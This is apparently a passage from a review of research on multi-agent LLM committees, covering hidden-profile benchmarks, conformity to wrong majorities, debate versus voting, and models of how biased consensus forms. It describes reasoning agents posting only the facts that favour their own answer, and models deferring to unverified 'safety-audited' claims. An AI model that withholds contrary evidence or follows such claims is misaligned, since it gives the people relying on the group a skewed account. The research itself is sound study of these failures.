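GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks and was also used to filter them. From 200 candidates, Li and colleagues kept those on which GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. GPT-4.1's low starting score therefore results from the selection, and the tasks may reflect its weaknesses. But Li and colleagues did not filter on accuracy after discussion, so the selection did not force groups to fail. Other models also started low and improved by very different amounts.

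The instructions matter more for anyone who wants to apply the result. HiddenBench agents do not know that their facts differ, and the prompt limits them to one or two sentences. A company that gives each agent its own file would normally tell the agents that their files differ.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, ran the same 65 tasks under more favorable conditions. Their prompt told each agent that every participant held one private piece of information, and that the answer might depend on facts it did not have. In each of three rounds, the reply form included a line for posting a private fact, which then stayed visible to everyone. Discussion produced large gains on HiddenBench across the nine models tested, which included the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Li and colleagues used different models, which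 limits the comparison, but the results still suggest that much of the failure comes from instructions that a developer can change. Telling agents about the information asymmetry had helped GPT-4.1 only modestly, so the dedicated line for facts may have contributed substantially.

### Members that share only what supports them

Members who have a place to post facts still have to decide which ones to post. Mansuri and colleagues examined this decision with their own hiring task, in which five agents choose between two candidates. Every finding about a candidate is positive and counts equally, so the better candidate is the one with more findings. The shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also privately holds one more finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. Each agent therefore sees four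 findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and starts out favoring the weaker one. Together, the agents hold eight findings for the weaker candidate and eleven for the stronger.

Now suppose each agent posts only the finding that supports its current choice. Every agent then sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and still only three for the stronger. Although the agents have exchanged true and relevant private facts, the weaker candidate looks better than before.

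Models that reason before they answer tended to post evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence that would have pointed the group to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that doesn't reason first, more often got enough evidence onto the board, but its groups less often drew the right conclusion from it. A group's accuracy was roughly the rate at which it posted enough evidence multiplied by the rate at which it then answered correctly, because groups almost never answered correctly without enough evidence. Overall, GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion, despite being the weaker model.

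This finding complicates the conclusion that members use facts well once they have them. That conclusion held for GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash when a program disclosed all the facts, in tasks where each private fact helps to rule out an option. It may not hold for weaker models or for evidence that members have to tally. The finding also supports the step in which members argue against the front-runner. A developer could go further and ask each member to post the fact in its file that counts most against its current answer.

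### What a message has to contain

Agents in many committees exchange answers with confidence levels, such as "Alder, 70%". In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) worked out when such reports are enough and when agents have to send the facts behind them.

Suppose one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Neither can tell whether they match, so each correctly reports a 50% probability of a match. The group can't work out the answer from those reports, no matter how well the agents reason. If each agent named the connector it knew about instead, the group would have the answer.

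Agents need to report only their probabilities when their private observations are independent of one another, given the true answer and the shared facts. The program can then combine the reports exactly by converting each probability into odds, multiplying the odds of all n agents, and dividing the product by the (n − 1)th power of the odds based on the shared facts alone. Each agent's odds already include the shared facts, so the division keeps those facts from being counted n times.

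For example, suppose a shared inspection puts the odds that a machine is faulty at 3 to 1. Three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each agent multiplies 3 by 7/3 and reports odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The combined odds are 7³/3², or about 38 to 1, which is a probability of 97.4%. Averaging the reports would give 87.5%, which is too low, and multiplying the reported odds without dividing by 3² would give 99.7%, which is too high.

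Chu and Shen tested both situations with Qwen3.5 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters. Combining probabilities gave the exact answer in the sensor task. In a harder version of the connector task, which added capacity and temperature requirements, combining probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60, while sending the specifications gave 60 out of 60. Purchasing decisions often resemble the connector task, because a fact in one file can change what a fact in another file means. For instance, late deliveries matter much more if the contract file shows that Alder pays no penalty for them.

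Members also need to know which facts the others require. In another task, one agent held a table of service decisions and another held the error code to look up. Each group could deliver only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the agent with the code spoke first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the table didn't know the code and had to send as much of the table as would fit, the models answered 74 correctly. This advantage disappeared when a compact encoding let the whole table fit. Asking first is therefore most useful when a member's file is much longer than the message it can send.

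However, the agents do not always ask. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first then did no better than sending part of the table. Even receiving the whole table is not always enough. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 cases correctly from a complete table of 1,024 entries, and needed a larger allowance for reasoning to get all 25 right.

### When the rare fact is the misleading one

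In HiddenBench, the shared facts point to a wrong option and the private facts to the right one, so a model can do well by ignoring the shared facts. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 91.3% of the time from the private facts alone, compared with about 70% from all the facts. HiddenBench will therefore overstate the benefit of a procedure that favours rare facts.

A second benchmark, CrossProfile, varies which agents hold which facts. Each of its 60 scenarios has five facts that support the right option, three true but misleading facts that favour a competitor, and four irrelevant facts. Each group can be shared or private, so each scenario has eight versions with identical wording. In one scenario, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier. One bidder has passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Either fact alone gives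 a distorted picture of that bidder.

Scripted agents stated all their facts, and a program kept only some of them for a final reader. Keeping the rarest facts gave 64.0% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B across all versions, about the same as keeping facts at random (64.5%). Accuracy was 96.7% when the supporting facts were private and the other facts were arranged as in a typical hidden profile, but 22.2% when the supporting facts were shared and the misleading ones were private. Prioritizing facts relevant to the decision did better on average, but it kept some of the misleading facts because they were relevant too.

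A summary of a committee's discussion should therefore preserve the main evidence for and against each option, because neither rarity nor relevance is a safe reason to keep a fact. In the purchasing committee, a private note that Birch once sent a faulty batch should not get more weight than a shared quotation just because only one member has seen it.

The way a program labels facts can also mislead the model that reads them. In these experiments, each line began with the names of the agents that had stated the fact, and the models gave more weight to facts with several names. In scenarios arranged like a hidden profile, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%, even though it had every fact in both cases. Removing them lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when the widely held facts were the useful ones. The names added no evidence in either case, because the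 experimenters had given the same fact to every agent. Likewise, if five members repeat Alder's price from the same quotation, they provide one piece of evidence, and the program should list it once.

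## Letting members revise their answers after hearing the others

After the members exchange facts, each answers again. A change from a wrong answer to a right one is called a helpful flip, and the reverse is a harmful flip. A developer who pays for this second answer needs to know how easily members follow a wrong majority, and whether a simple vote among the first answers would have done as well.

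### How often models follow a wrong majority

In the 1950s, Solomon Asch placed one real participant among seven to nine actors and asked everyone which of three lines matched a fourth. On some trials the actors, who answered first, all named the same wrong line. Participants gave the same wrong answer on about 32% of those trials.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a similar test on language models. A model first answers a multiple-choice question alone. If it is right, it sees the question again in a fresh context, below the answers of seven "previous participants" who all chose the same wrong option. The experimenters wrote these answers in advance, and each is a single letter with no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of trials in which the model switches to the majority's letter.

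The test covered twelve open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of questions on line lengths, science and logic. On average, models conformed on 13.3% of trials when they had to reply with only a letter, and on 6.7% when they could reason first. Both rates are well below Asch's 32%. The comparison is loose, though, because almost anyone could match Asch's lines, while some of these questions were hard for the models. On a text version of the line task, five of the twelve models conformed on more than 32% of trials without reasoning, and all five had eight billion parameters or fewer.

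Without reasoning, Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, conformed at an average rate of 40.8%, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. Larger models mostly conformed less, apparently because they could solve more of the questions. Without reasoning, though, the link between size and conformity was too weak to be statistically significant across twelve models.

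In Asch's experiment, the conformity rate fell from 32% to 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer. Soffer and colleagues tried the same with the models, replacing one or more of the seven wrong answers with the right one. The table shows the models' conformity rates without reasoning.

| Models | No right peers | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters (two models) | 27.8% | 29.2% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 3.5% |
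| 7 to 14 billion (six models) | 10.4% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 27 billion or more (four models) | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

A single peer with the right answer helped the large models slightly and did not help the smaller ones. The smaller models usually dropped the wrong answer only when peers with the right answer were close to a majority or had one. A lone dissenter with the right answer therefore cannot be relied on to correct a committee of small models, at least if it gives no reasons.

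### Labels that change whom a model follows

Soffer and colleagues also told the model which group it belonged to and labelled each peer's answer with a group. One version used arbitrary groups, "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The others separated AI systems from people, or the model's own family from GPT models. Without labels, the conformity rate was 13.3%.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group | Wrong majority from its own group, one right peer from the other |
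|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 22.5% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 21.6% |

Models followed their own group a little more than an unlabelled majority, and in most cases followed the other group much less. The last column matters most for a committee of mixed models, where the member that spots a mistake may well come from a different company. When an outsider gave the right answer, models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong answer.

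A claimed credential had a larger effect. When the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-audited or safety-aligned, conformity rose to 23.5%, and to 35.8% when one peer without the credential gave the right answer. Nothing in the prompt verified the credential, so a member could gain influence by claiming one.

Reasoning removed most of these effects. When models reasoned, they followed their own group on 8.1% of trials and the other group on 5.6%, averaged over the three kinds of label. These two figures differ significantly from each other, so a small effect probably remains. Soffer and colleagues conclude that group membership largely stops mattering, because neither figure differs significantly from the unlabelled rate of 6.7%. A developer loses nothing by leaving out labels that carry no information about the question, and should do so even if the members reason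 before they answer.

### Pressure on questions of opinion

Many committees discuss questions that have no agreed answer, such as how much a late delivery matters. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, asked models yes-or-no questions about topics such as green energy. Each prompt gave the model's earlier answer and the percentage of its peers that had answered the opposite. The models rarely changed their answers when few peers disagreed, but became much more likely to do so around a threshold, beyond which further disagreement had little added effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash shifted only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini shifted when a minority did. The prompt told the models to take their peers' responses into account, so that instruction may explain some of the shift.

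Newer models changed their answers much less in a different setting. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three members debated 50 political and social questions. The members were models from the GPT-5.6 family and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. A member's last answer matched its first in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the committee's makeup.

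The members' statements about agreement changed far more. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when told to stress-test one another's positions. The tone of a transcript, whether heated or friendly, is therefore poor evidence that members reconsidered anything or gave way. No member faced more than two others, and the questions had no right answers, so Qian's results do not show that new models would resist a wrong majority of seven.

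### Why members follow one another

One explanation is that other members' answers are evidence, so following them can be rational. Suppose a member is 90% sure of Birch (odds of 9 to 1) and its seven peers all choose Alder. If each peer is right only 60% of the time but they err independently, their agreement gives odds of 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1, in favour of Alder. The member should switch, because Alder is now about 65% likely to be right. But if the peers share so many errors that their agreement provides only as much evidence as two independent answers, the odds for Alder are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. Birch is then still 80% likely to be right, and the member should keep its answer.

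The Asch-style test counts both cases as failures because the experimenters chose only trials on which the majority was wrong. A model that followed its peers exactly when the odds favoured them would still show some conformity. The higher rates on hard questions fit this explanation, since a model has more reason to rely on others where it is less reliable itself. The effects of the group labels do not fit it, because "Group Blue" gives no information about accuracy, and a right answer from an outsider is no reason to trust the majority more.

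A second explanation is that training to please human raters gives a model a general tendency to agree, as Du and colleagues suggested of their own agents. Soffer and colleagues point out that such a model should defer most to people, whereas their models followed AI majorities more than human ones. A general tendency to agree also does not explain why a model would agree less with a labelled outsider than with an unlabelled stranger.

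Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tried to counter the tendency with a prompt that promised the model a payoff for each correct answer and told it to maximise the total. Harmful flips did not fall significantly, and in many cases they increased. This is weak evidence about the cause, because one sentence in a prompt may not undo the effects of training. A better test would compare the same model before and after training on human preferences, but all twelve models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* were already instruction-tuned.

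The third possible cause is repetition. Language models predict text from the text before it, so seven lines ending in "C" may make another "C" more likely regardless of the question. This fits the drop in conformity when models reason before answering, because the reasoning puts other text between the list and the answer. But repetition cannot be the whole cause. The labels changed conformity even though the same letters appeared the same number of times, and the models that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested shifted their answers when the prompt contained only percentages. A cleaner test would compare seven separate lines with one sentence reporting that all seven peers chose C.

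All three probably contribute, in proportions that vary by model. The practical difference is that better information about the peers' accuracy would help if members treat answers as evidence, while a shorter or less repetitive prompt would help if they copy. (Measuring either effect also requires separating conformity from the random changes that occur when a model answers twice.)

### Whether discussion beats a vote

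Harmful flips would be tolerable if discussion still gave members better joint answers than a vote on their initial answers, but Estornell and Liu gave theoretical reasons in 2024 to doubt that it does. They described what Wynn and colleagues call a "tyranny of the majority", in which members holding a minority view tend to adopt the most common answer whether or not it is right. According to *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), the wrong majority in Estornell and Liu's account can arise from misconceptions the models share.

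Estornell and Liu also predicted that debate would improve when members differ in ability. Wynn and colleagues tested this with groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in all ten combinations. They compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. They used 100 questions from each of three sets and repeated the experiment five times.

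On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debate, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, seven groups did worse and three did better, with an average loss of 3.4 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, six groups improved and four declined, and the average change was close to zero. Many of the individual changes are no larger than the error margins. The common-sense results are more convincing because all ten groups declined, although the groups were built from the same three models.

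The group with one of each model gained the most, rising from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. After each of the five largest gains in the experiment, the group still scored lower than its best member alone. Debate can recover some of the accuracy lost by including weak members in a vote, but in these cases leaving them out would have worked better.

Besides hearing from its peers, a debating member gets a second attempt at the question and a longer prompt, and either could change its answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) controlled for both in *The Cost of Consensus*. They used teams of ten copies of one model, which answered three times and then voted. In one version, the members read one another's reasoning before revising. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third, they saw only their own previous answer. The questions came from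 GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU.

| Model and questions | Reading peers | Reading unrelated text | Revising alone | Tokens for reading peers, relative to revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 3.4 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 2.2 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 times |
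| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 2.8 times |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 2.7 times |

Reading peers' responses never gave the best result, although the differences for Llama are not statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, Ministral's team lost 27.6 points when members read peers' responses, but it also lost 17.0 points when they read unrelated text as a control. Much of the loss therefore came from the longer prompt rather than from deference to other members.

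Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. On the MMLU questions, Qwen's team was less accurate when its members read one another's answers than when they revised alone, even though more of them backed the most common answer (an average of 90%, compared with 82%).

These teams were at a disadvantage because the models are small and the program cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens, perhaps a hundred words, and listed the most confident peers first. Members that could read complete arguments might do better. The experiment is good evidence against adding brief, unstructured discussion to a team of small identical models, but much weaker evidence about other committees.

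*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting more broadly, using five copies of one model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote among the first answers, which needs no extra rounds, averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single copy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

For Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from one set of 100 arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate with the highest average score got 76%. Without those problems, debate scores 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by about two points on the remaining questions. Du and colleagues had found that debate did much better than voting on arithmetic with gpt-3.5-turbo. The effect of discussion evidently depends on the model as well as the type of question, so a result from one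 model is a poor basis for designing a committee of other models.

### Why discussion alone need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. Their argument is that a member's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity that moves at random but whose expected next value always equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game behaves this way. The argument rests on three assumptions:

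1. Each member has a number of points for every possible answer, and picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the points.
2. After each round, the member adds one point to an answer for every member it heard give that answer, counting itself.
3. The members it hears have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it has.

The third assumption holds automatically for identical models that all hear one another. Suppose a member has S points in total and a share p of them on the right answer, and it hears n answers. It expects np of those answers to be right, so its expected share after the round is

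(pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

In the purchasing committee, for example, each of the five members starts with three points for Birch, the right choice, and two for Alder, so each picks Birch with probability 60%. If four members pick Birch, everyone adds four points to Birch and one to Alder, and each member's belief in Birch rises to 70%. If only two pick Birch, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, the belief is still exactly 60%.

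After one round of discussion, the majority vote is right slightly less often, 66.7% of the time instead of 68.3%, even though each member is still right 60% of the time. The members have all heard the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and voting improves accuracy less.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption, that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Suppose instead that each answer for Birch adds two points, because it comes with a note about the €0.60 freight charge that the others can check, while an answer for Alder still adds one. After a round, each member is right 68% of the time on average, and a majority is right 79% of the time. Discussion now improves on the original vote by more than ten percentage points.

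Choi and colleagues report that their members' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the martingale model predicts. But the model does not easily explain the arithmetic results. Single copies of Qwen were right 81% of the time, so if discussion had only made all five members agree, the vote should also have been right about 81% of the time. It was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after three, so discussion probably made the individual members worse on those problems. The martingale is best treated as a neutral baseline, since real discussions can raise or lower accuracy.

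To see how much changing the discussion could help, Choi and colleagues had members keep any right answer once they had given it. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. A real committee can't do this because the program would need to know the answers already. The researchers also tried a practical substitute, telling members to keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised average accuracy over all seven sets from 73.3% to 76.3% after two rounds, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

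### When a second answer is worth having

Members can still benefit from hearing one another. A member that is usually less accurate than its peers will improve by following them, and a rule against changing answers would prevent helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Reasoning made models less likely to follow a wrong majority, but Soffer and colleagues cite a study by Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) in which it also made models less willing to accept a correct one.

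Whether flips help on balance depends on how often members are right to begin with. Let a be the share of members' answers that are right before a round, g the share of wrong answers that become right, and h the share of right answers that become wrong. Afterwards, the share of right answers is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g,

which is an improvement only if a is less than g/(g + h).

On the MMLU questions in *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen corrected 18.9% of its wrong answers after reading its peers' responses and abandoned 12.9% of its right ones. At those flip rates, revision improves accuracy only for members that are right less than 59% of the time. A single copy began at 57%, so the gains and losses should nearly cancel. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote when favourable flip rates don't produce better team answers, but the starting accuracy may explain much of the shortfall. On GSM-Hard, Ministral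 abandoned 70.0% of its right answers and corrected 10.7% of its wrong ones, so discussion would help only members that were right less than 13% of the time.

Flip rates should be better when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. A member can check another's calculation line by line, which may be why GSM8K was the only set on which most of the groups that Wynn and colleagues tested improved. On a common-sense question, members often have nothing to check except how many others agree. But being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee better flip rates, as Qwen's arithmetic results show.

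Discussion may also help when members approach a question differently. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen the personas of a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, and tested them on professional medicine questions. Debate scored up to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for voting, but the difference is only five questions out of 272, so this is weak evidence. The case for discussion is much stronger when members hold different facts, because a vote among first answers cannot combine them.

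This is a reason for the coffee-machine maker to have members share the freight note and the delivery record along with their reasons, and to keep how many members prefer each supplier out of the prompt. A member that had missed the €0.60 freight charge could then add it to €4.10 and correct its answer without knowing how many others had chosen Birch.

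## Setting the rounds, the randomness and the size of the group

A committee that lets its members revise their answers can end up nearly unanimous even if no member had much of a preference at first. Suppose Alder's lower headline price gives each member of a purchasing committee a 52.5% chance of choosing Alder over Birch. After ten rounds, the members might still be almost evenly split, or about 94% of them might back Alder. The outcome depends on how closely members follow one another and how much randomness goes into their answers. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) explains the difference with a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

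### How a slight leaning grows

Each answer of Alder scores +1 and each answer of Birch scores −1, and m is the average score. If three of five members choose Alder, m is (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The share of members choosing Alder is (1 + m)/2.

A member's own leaning, h, pushes it towards Alder if h is positive. The majority adds a push of J × m, where J measures conformity. The total push is

x = Jm + h.

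The model turns this push into odds of e^(2bx) for Alder, where a larger b means less randomness. Okawa sets b to 1 divided by the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model departs from its most probable answer. With these odds, the probability of Alder minus the probability of Birch is tanh(bx). The function tanh stays close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. In a large group the chance differences between members mostly cancel, so the average after the next round is

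m(t + 1) = tanh[b(J m(t) + h)].

The table follows a large group that starts evenly split (m = 0), with b = 1 and a slight leaning of h = 0.05. Each cell gives m and the share of members choosing Alder.

| Update | J = 0.5 | J = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 (52.5%) | 0.05 (52.5%) |
| 2 | 0.07 (53.7%) | 0.12 (56.2%) |
| 3 | 0.09 (54.4%) | 0.23 (61.6%) |
| 5 | 0.10 (54.8%) | 0.55 (77.5%) |
| 8 | 0.10 (54.9%) | 0.85 (92.5%) |
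| Settled | 0.10 (55.0%) | 0.88 (93.9%) |

The group settles at 55 to 45 when conformity is weak and at 94 to 6 when it is strong, although no member has learned anything new about the suppliers.

The behaviour changes abruptly at bJ = 1, which physicists call a phase transition. While m is small, each update multiplies the lean by about bJ and adds bh. If bJ is 0.5, the contributions to the lean are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which add up to 0.10. If bJ is 1.5, each contribution is larger than the last until tanh levels off.

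Above the threshold, the starting split also matters. With J = 1.5 and no leaning, any small imbalance would grow until the group settled at about 93 to 7, so the choice of supplier would depend on chance. Even with the slight leaning towards Alder, a group that began with 60% for Birch would settle at about 92 to 8 in favour of Birch, and more rounds would not reverse the result.

The equation works the same way whether the leaning is right or wrong. If members leaned slightly towards the better supplier, they would become nearly unanimous for it instead. In both cases, the final split greatly overstates how strongly the members' own judgement favours the winner.

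There is good evidence that language models can behave roughly like this. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as cats or dogs, mostly in groups of 50. An agent saw a list of the others' opinions and then named its own. The same S-shaped curve fitted almost every combination of model and topic, though the values for conformity and leaning differed.

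De Marzo and colleagues also started groups with 95% of agents on the side that the model disfavoured. Groups usually got stuck when the equation predicted that they could. The equation predicted this for about 60% of the topics with a Gemini model, and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini using minimal reasoning. These agents could not give reasons or see their own previous answers, so a committee that discusses evidence may get stuck less often.

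### Why small committees change gradually

Debating committees usually have about three to ten members, too few for random variation to average out. In a committee of five, one changed answer moves m by 0.4. Five members answering at random would have an average imbalance of 0.375 in one direction or the other, so some agreement appears even far below the threshold.

Above the threshold, a chance majority in an early round can outweigh the members' leaning. If five members each choose Alder with probability 52.5%, Birch has the majority in 45% of first rounds. The committee may then build on that majority and end up nearly unanimous for Birch, even though its members slightly favour Alder.

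As randomness increases, average agreement therefore falls gradually in a small committee but abruptly in a very large group. In Okawa's calculations, the change was gradual for 11 agents and abrupt for 1,000. *Physics of Agents* (2026) locates the middle of this transition by finding the noise level at which a group's net opinion varies most. With less noise, the group locks into one arrangement, and with more noise, its net opinion stays near zero. Near the middle, small changes in settings are likely to alter a committee's verdicts.

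### Experiments with investors and judges

Okawa tested the idea on two practical tasks, using the debate protocol of Du and colleagues with seven rounds and temperatures from 0 to 1.5. In one task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano each proposed a portfolio for $10,000, read the others' proposals and revised their own. Okawa measured the share of the money in American assets. In the other task, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged 148 pairs of responses, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The bias in this task was a judge's preference for its own model's writing.

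At low temperatures the groups reached a biased agreement within one or two rounds. The investors concentrated on American assets and the GPT-3.5 judges favoured GPT-3.5's responses. At higher temperatures the initial biases had less effect. At temperatures below about 0.5, the portfolios also earned lower returns and the judges agreed less with human ratings.

The judging result is more informative than the portfolio result because human ratings provide a separate standard. A portfolio full of American assets is not necessarily a mistake, and Okawa measured returns over only about five weeks. The prompts also told agents to revise their answers based on the others' opinions, which probably encouraged conformity.

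Okawa also used two simpler tasks that allowed closer control. Agents chose between the symbols O and I, or assigned a job to Jane or John, and neither task had a right answer. Okawa could make one option slightly more probable by adjusting the model's output directly. At low temperatures, even a weak preference for one option could make groups of GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-V3 nearly unanimous.

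The equation matched the final results of groups of 11 well, but this was a fairly easy test because Okawa had fitted its parameters to the same kind of debate. In a harder test, Okawa estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents and used them to predict groups containing one GPT-4.1, one Llama 405B and one DeepSeek. The predictions were close. Across different strengths of leaning, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in the identical groups and between −0.5 and 0.2 in the mixed ones.

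Mixing helps in the model because members with different leanings and degrees of conformity do not all tip at the same point. Okawa also tried mixing temperatures in the practical tasks, and the gains were small:

| Task and measure | All members at 1.5 | Mixed temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, bias | 0.918 ± 0.010 | 0.898 ± 0.010 |
| Investment, return above the market | 1.52 ± 0.11 | 1.61 ± 0.12 |
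| Judging, bias | 0.895 ± 0.038 | 0.876 ± 0.003 |
| Judging, agreement with people | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.878 ± 0.015 |

All four differences are in the hoped-for direction, but they could be due to chance. The drop in investment bias is about one and a half times its uncertainty, and each of the other three differences is only about half its uncertainty. The investors were heavily biased towards American assets with either arrangement. Mixed temperatures are easy to try, but these results give little reason to rely on them.

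### What temperature can and cannot fix

Raising the temperature lowers b and can bring bJ below 1, but it also changes what members answer before they read anything. Suppose a model gives Alder a 70% chance at temperature 1. It will choose Alder 99.98% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 64% of the time at 1.5. Five copies at 0.1 would almost always agree without exchanging any messages.

Agreement at low temperature is therefore weak evidence of conformity. When Okawa fitted the equation to the Jane-or-John debates, the conformity estimate was negative for the GPT models, which would mean that members moved away from the majority. If that estimate is right, conformity is unlikely to explain why groups of GPT-4.1 Nano were nearly unanimous.

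*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) more directly separated the influence of a shared leaning from that of neighbours. Each agent had a place on a square grid, saw whether each of its four neighbours was in the state "yes" or "no", and chose its own state. The shared leaning had much more effect than the neighbours for all three small open models tested. At the lowest temperature, the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B imply that an agent would still say "yes" about 94% of the time if all four neighbours said "no". The question had no content, so a habit of saying "yes" could matter far more there than in a purchasing decision.

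De Nobili swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no" throughout half of the runs. A developer could run a similar check by swapping the suppliers' names or their order. If the committee's verdict follows the name or position, the members are probably responding to that and not to the evidence. To isolate the effect of discussion, the developer can also have the members revise their answers alone at the same temperature, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did.

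The effect of temperature also varies widely between models. De Nobili's Llama agents agreed almost completely at temperatures up to 0.2 and lost most of that agreement by 1.0, while Mistral-7B stayed nearly unanimous even at 3.2. De Marzo and colleagues found no significant change in the conformity curve between 0.1 and 0.5. One likely reason temperature can have so little effect is that a model may be almost certain of its answer. If it gives one option a 99.99% chance at temperature 1, it will still choose that option 99.8% of the time at 1.5.

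A higher temperature adds no information, even when it reduces agreement. The added randomness may lead a member that has misread the freight note to choose Birch, but it may also lead a member that has read it correctly to choose Alder. Reducing conformity directly, for example by leaving the vote count out of the prompt, does not introduce these random errors.

Like the martingale model of debate, the two-option model treats a bare vote for Birch and a vote backed by the delivery record as equally influential. Okawa extends the equation to three or more options, but each answer must still come from a fixed list, which excludes a recommendation such as "buy from Birch unless Alder drops the freight charge". The equation is useful for predicting how agreement spreads, but much less so for predicting whether a committee that shares evidence will be right.

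### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, August 2026), Flint and colleagues studied groups of two to more than ten thousand agents playing a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two words simultaneously. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt contained its last five turns and did not mention a wider group.

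The experiment covered eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. All agents in a group used the same model. Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated the groups from those probabilities. The simulated results were close to those from live agents.

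Interaction changed the models' initial preferences in different ways:

- Llama agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American" at the start, and groups of 24 settled on it more often than that preference would suggest.
- GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" more often.
- A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

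The reversal is the hardest to predict from tests of a single agent. It can happen because a model's answer depends on its recent turns. A model that prefers one word when its memory is empty may respond more strongly to successes with the other. Okawa's basic equation, with one fixed preference and an even start, cannot produce a reversal.

Larger groups also gave more predictable results. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" rose steadily:

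| Number of agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

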